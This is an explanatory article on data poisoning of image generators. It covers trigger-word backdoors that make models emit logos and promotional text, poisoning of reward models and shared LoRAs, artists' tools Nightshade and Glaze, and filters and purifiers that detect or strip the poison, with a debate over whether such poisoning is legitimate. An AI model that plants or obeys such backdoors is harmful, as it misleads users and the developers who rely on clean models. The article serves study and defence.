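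An attacker can build this chain with two kinds of training pair. One kind pairs a request containing the trigger word with a picture that includes the logo, and the other pairs such a picture with promotional text. No pair connects the trigger word directly to the text. Braun and colleagues report that altering 1% of the training samples is enough to establish the chain, and that data poisoning against the model JanusPro had an average success rate of 63.1%. In a separate attack, they changed the weights of another model, Liquid, which then produced matching pictures and text in 55% of cases.

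One proposed defence is to train the model on the same image-text pairs in both directions, from text to image and from image to text. This reportedly weakens the link between trigger and message substantially while preserving the model's general abilities.

### Other ways into a generator

Attackers could also poison the data used to adjust a generator after its main training. Many developers make these adjustments with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of pictures and then scores the generator's output. BadReward, an attack from 2025, targets this preference data. If the poison makes the reward model give high scores to the wrong pictures, the generator learns to produce them even though its own image-caption data is clean.

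Poisoning can also spread through shared LoRAs, small files of weight changes that users often use to customise a generator instead of retraining the whole model. In the main Silent Branding experiments, the victim trained a LoRA on the poisoned pictures, so anyone who shared the file could pass the logo on without sharing the data. Sun and colleagues' attacker used a LoRA to plant the hidden logo deliberately. Someone who downloads a LoRA can't inspect the pictures it was trained on, and a check of the original generator would find nothing wrong.

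### How much of the data is poison

The next table compares the poisoning rates in the experiments that added pictures to a fine-tuning set. The experiments measured their results differently, so only the rates are comparable.

| Attack | Other data in the fine-tuning set | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying with SilentBadDiffusion | 3,000 LAION pictures | 5–15% | 17–55% of images from the listing prompt were copies |
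| Copying with SilentBadDiffusion | 60,000 web pictures | 0.20% | 1.1% of images from the listing prompt were copies |
| Disguised symbol | 1,000 photos of faces | 9% | Symbol in 3 of 20 images |
| Hateful memes from ordinary prompts | None | 100% | All four memes worked with 20 samples |
| Logo without a trigger | Clean Midjourney pictures, except at 100% | 25–100% | Logo in 10.5–45% of images |
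| Logo with a common phrase | Clean Midjourney pictures | 1–25% | Logo in 6.5–65% of images |

High poisoning rates are realistic when the attacker supplies the whole dataset, as in the Silent Branding scenario, or controls the fine-tuning, as in the attack with memes, but not when the attacker can only plant pictures on the web. Five per cent of LAION-400M would be 20 million pictures, and even 0.20% would be 800,000. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could control that smaller share of the pictures in some datasets by buying expired domains, though not the captions.

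Only SilentBadDiffusion has results at poisoning rates below 1%. Halving its poisoning rate from 0.40% to 0.20% cut the copying rate to about a quarter, from 4.62% to 1.13%. None of the attacks in the table involved training a generator from scratch, where each poisoned image would be mixed with far more clean data.

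## Do artists' poisoning tools survive filtering and real training?

The group behind Nightshade also offers it as a free program that artists can run on their own pictures. According to Scientific American, artists worried about image generators began emailing University of Chicago computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng in 2022. The two had earlier built a tool that alters photographs to confuse facial recognition. Their group released Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade 1.0 in January 2024.

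Glaze is meant to protect one artist from imitation, and it can help even if no other artist uses it. It moves the features of a drawing towards a different style, so that a generator fine-tuned on that artist's pictures copies the style poorly. Nightshade targets the base models that people customise. It does damage only if enough altered pictures of the same subject end up in one training set, so an artist who uses it depends on many others doing the same.

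The developers present Nightshade as a deterrent. MediaNama (2024), an Indian technology news site, quotes them as calling opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable" and says they want to make unlicensed training more expensive, not to destroy anyone's model. Only companies that ignore opt-outs should collect the poison. They must then find and clean it or risk a damaged model, and at some point a licence becomes cheaper. Shawn Shan told Keegan (2023), a journalist at The Markup, that he wanted companies and artists to have a reason to work together. Nightshade can only affect images scraped after an artist has altered them, so older copies remain usable.

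The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* recommends against labelling altered pictures as "Nightshaded", because model trainers would filter them out. But an artist who opted out of training wanted their pictures left out. Hiding the poison makes sense only if the aim is to make all unlicensed scraping risky, including scraping of unaltered pictures.

### Downloads and actual use

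By Shan and colleagues' own count, Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, a response Zhao called "simply beyond anything we imagined". The newest figure with a clear source is over 8.8 million downloads for both tools combined, given on the LightShed project's website, which cites a Forbes article from April 2025. It isn't clear how many of those are for Nightshade.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many altered pictures are online. In *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, Januseva and Zarina (2025) surveyed 45 artists, mostly young and many of them hobbyists. Although 80% published their work online, four used Glaze and two used Nightshade. Processing time may put people off. On a computer without a suitable graphics card, Januseva and Zarina needed about an hour per picture for Nightshade and two to three hours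 for Glaze.

### Filters that catch half the poison

Shan and colleagues tested whether a developer could filter out Nightshade's poisoned images before training. They reported precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned samples that are flagged).

One filter removes pairs with an unusually high training loss. A clean generator should predict the noise poorly when a picture has cat-like features and a caption about a dog. This filter had 73% precision and 47% recall. Unusual but harmless pictures also produce a high loss, so they are hard to separate from poisoned ones.

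Another filter removes pairs whose picture and caption have a low CLIP similarity. It had 63% precision and the same 47% recall. Nightshade's captions fit what its pictures show, so its pairs are unlikely to have a low similarity.

Removing 47% of the poison did not stop the attack because the attacker had more samples than the attack needed. Of 300 poison samples, 159 would remain. The attack on SDXL still succeeded 96% of the time with 200 samples and 85% with 100, so the filter should lower the success rate by only a few percentage points. Running both filters wouldn't help much either. If they missed samples independently, about 84 of the 300 (28%) would pass both.

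An attacker can also compensate by publishing more. If an attack needs n samples to reach the training set and the filter has recall r, the attacker has to supply

$$\frac{n}{1-r}$$

At 47% recall, this is less than twice as many. At 99%, it is a hundred times as many.

The precision figures would be much lower on real web data, where poison is rarer. Suppose 100 of a million pairs are poison and a filter catches 47 of them but also flags 1% of the clean pairs. It would flag almost 10,000 clean pairs, so its precision would be about 0.5%. A developer could probably accept this because losing 1% of a web dataset does little harm, so low recall is the bigger problem.

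Shan and colleagues also considered watching for concepts that suddenly become more frequent. A few hundred extra pictures of dogs might stand out in a small update, but the mix of subjects in scraped data also changes with news and fashions. Another option is to look for gradient outliers, samples that push the model's weights in an unusual direction. Scraped data contains many unusual but harmless samples, so this check has much the same problem as the loss filter, and it requires computing a gradient for every sample.

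### A detector trained on the tools themselves

All of these filters look for side effects of poisoning in general. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, instead trained a network to recognise the alterations made by Nightshade and Glaze. Anyone can download these tools, so the team could produce as many altered pictures as it needed for training.

Martin and colleagues describe how it works. The network is an autoencoder whose encoder learns to suppress the content of the picture, so that the decoder outputs only an estimate $\hat\delta$ of the perturbation. The program then measures the entropy of this estimate, which is low when the estimate is nearly blank and higher when it contains a pattern. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program flags the picture and can clean it by subtraction:

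$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

LightShed detected Nightshade with a true positive rate of 99.98% and a true negative rate of 100%. The true positive rate is the same as recall, so by the formula above, an attacker who needed 100 samples to get through would have to publish 5,000 times as many, or 500,000. Foerster and colleagues also report that one model can recognise several kinds of perturbation, and that LightShed effectively removes the ones it finds.

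A developer who only detects the poison will probably drop the picture, which gives the artist what an opt-out was supposed to achieve, but one who removes it can train on the picture as if the artist had done nothing.

LightShed was trained on tools its creators could run, so a new version that perturbs images differently might escape it until someone retrained the network. But artists and their allies can't keep a widely distributed program secret for long. Pictures already posted are more vulnerable, because their owners can't update copies that others have downloaded.

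Martin and colleagues' analysis from December 2025 partly explains why the perturbations are so easy to recognise. They found that Glaze and Nightshade concentrate their changes along the main directions already present in the picture's frequency pattern, rather than scattering them like random noise, so the changes are more regular than they look. Using both tools on one picture made the alteration easier to detect. The Nightshade guide recommends running Nightshade first for people who want both, and warns only that the tools "step on each other's toes a bit".

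### Washing pictures without knowing the tool

A developer may not need a detector at all. IMPRESS, a method from 2023, builds on the same weakness that gave away Lu and colleagues' disguised pictures, which changed when an autoencoder compressed and rebuilt them. In simplified form, it looks for a picture $x_p$ that solves

$$\min_{x_p}\; d(x_p,\,x) + \alpha\, d\big(x_p,\,D(E(x_p))\big)$$

where x is the protected picture, E and D are the two halves of the generator's autoencoder, and d measures the difference between two pictures. The first term keeps the result close to the original, and the second makes it survive compression. Glaze's developers replied that IMPRESS works on historical art styles but fails on contemporary ones, which are what Glaze is meant to protect.

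Noisy upscaling is simpler. It adds random noise to the picture, then runs software that enlarges and sharpens it, replacing much of the perturbation along with the noise. In some tests, people couldn't reliably tell the cleaned pictures from unprotected originals. It removes the perturbation best from pictures with flat colours and little texture, such as many cartoons and illustrations. Nightshade's developers acknowledge that its changes are also most visible on such pictures.

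Most of this evidence concerns Glaze. After researchers demonstrated a new attack on it, the developers made changes in version 2.1 to resist the attack, according to the University of Chicago's *Glaze* website. The site's front page doesn't mention LightShed. When the developers released Nightshade, they had already cautioned that it was unlikely to stay future-proof.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes (2026)* reports that ordinary image-editing models can also strip protective perturbations, and predicts that the problem will get worse as those models improve. If that holds, a developer wouldn't need specialised software. Cleaning still takes compute, which the deterrence argument relies on, and the purifier that Wu and colleagues tested against mislabelled pictures was far too slow for a web-scale dataset.

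Hardening the generator avoids that drawback. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding (2025)* describes an autoencoder trained so that small changes to the pixels have less effect on the latent. The researchers tested it against Nightshade by fine-tuning a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic, varying the share of poison and the strength of the perturbation. They report that the hardened version resisted the attack. Developers who adopted such an autoencoder for image quality or stability would gain some protection without looking for poison.

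### What happened to one artist's drawings

Januseva and Zarina ran an independent comparison of the tools on contemporary digital art. They made several protected copies of a set of 20 unpublished character drawings by Januseva, using Glaze, Nightshade and Mist, which embeds a visible repeating pattern to spoil a generator's output. They then trained a separate LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each set. Seventy-one people rated how closely the generated pictures resembled the originals and said whether they would use each kind of protection.

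| Protection | Rated similarity to the originals | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | – |
| Glaze, default | 50.9% | 38.0% |
| Nightshade | 47.4% | 45.1% |
| Nightshade and Glaze | 42.9% | 47.9% |
| Mist, low | 33.3% | 76.1% |
| Glaze, high | 28.1% | 60.6% |
| Mist, default | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| Mist, high | 8.9% | 49.3% |

Januseva and Zarina counted a protection as successful if it lowered the rating by at least 20 percentage points, but Nightshade lowered it by 11. Nightshade showed no benefit on two automatic measures of similarity, where its pictures scored slightly closer to the originals than the unprotected model's did. People who rejected Nightshade mostly said it protected too little.

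Glaze is the tool designed to block imitation, so the low score is only weak evidence against Nightshade. It is more relevant that the word Nightshade attacked kept its meaning. The software had identified the subject of the drawings as "character", and every test prompt included that word, but the model still drew characters. This happened even though every picture in the fine-tuning set was poisoned and was used 200 times in training. But 20 poison samples are fewer than the 50 in Shan and colleagues' smallest successful tests, and a LoRA changes only part of the network. Januseva and Zarina attribute the result to the difference in set-up. A test on one artist's drawings can't be conclusive, but many hobbyists do copy a style by fine-tuning on about 20 pictures.

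### No documented effect on a commercial generator

No published study or company report documents Nightshade changing what a commercially trained generator draws. All reported successful attacks took place in experiments where researchers added the poison themselves. An effect on a commercial model could have gone unreported, because companies rarely disclose their training data and a developer who found a corrupted concept would have little reason to announce it.

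These tools will probably have little effect, though. Changing a common subject in a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures could take thousands of poison samples, all attacking the same word. The software helps with this by having users choose a single tag per picture. Its developers explain that the attack is strongest when every picture of a car moves towards the same wrong subject, such as a cow, so two strangers who both tag "car" should reinforce each other. But the guide also recommends specific tags, such as "supergirl" instead of "girl", which spreads the poison over more words. These rarer words are easier to corrupt, but fewer people will attack each one.

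Poisoning tools could deter scrapers without damaging any model if scrapers feared them, but recent events aren't encouraging. According to The Straits Times' *Singaporean photographer Zhang Jingna fights to keep art safe from AI scrapers*, people scraped Cara, an artists' platform with 1.5 million registered users, three times in August 2026. The first scraper took over 12 million images despite the site's "NoAI" tags. He later apologised and took the data down, apparently because of the hurt he had caused and not because he feared poison. A copycat's dataset stayed online. Cara offers its users Glaze, so some of the images may well be protected. These scrapers were individuals sharing data with developers, and a large company with more to lose might be more cautious.

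### Is it legitimate?

Supporters argue that artists are only altering their own pictures, which nobody has to download, and that a developer who takes them against the owner's wishes accepts the risk. Zhao has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in a lunch that a colleague keeps stealing from the fridge. An article reposted by SoylentNews discusses whether poisoning is a form of civil disobedience, comparing it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and to hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes.

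Critics quoted by Breen in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* compare poisoning to illegal hacking. The reposted article says that computer-misuse laws in the United States or Britain might apply, that interfering with a model would probably breach a company's terms of service, and that the legal position of individual users is unclear. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on developers, who must take measures to prevent and detect poisoning.

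An important question is whether leaving a harmful file where someone will take it without permission counts as attacking them. Unlike a hacker, the artist never enters the developer's systems, but the artist does intend the harm. The hot sauce comparison also leaves out the model's users, since someone who asks a poisoned generator for a dog took nothing from anybody. People also repost pictures without their original opt-out tags, so a developer who honours every tag could still collect poisoned images.

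The comparison with Parks is also imperfect, because she acted openly and accepted arrest, whereas Nightshade's developers recommend that users keep quiet about which pictures they have altered. Using it is therefore closer to the salt in the sugar bowl, which was sabotage. Sabotage can still be justified when someone faces a serious wrong and has no better remedy, and artists whose opt-outs are ignored can reasonably argue that they are in that position. Their case would be stronger if the poison demonstrably worked. A tool that model developers can filter out puts little pressure on the companies that can afford the filter, and most of the remaining risk falls on small developers who can't.
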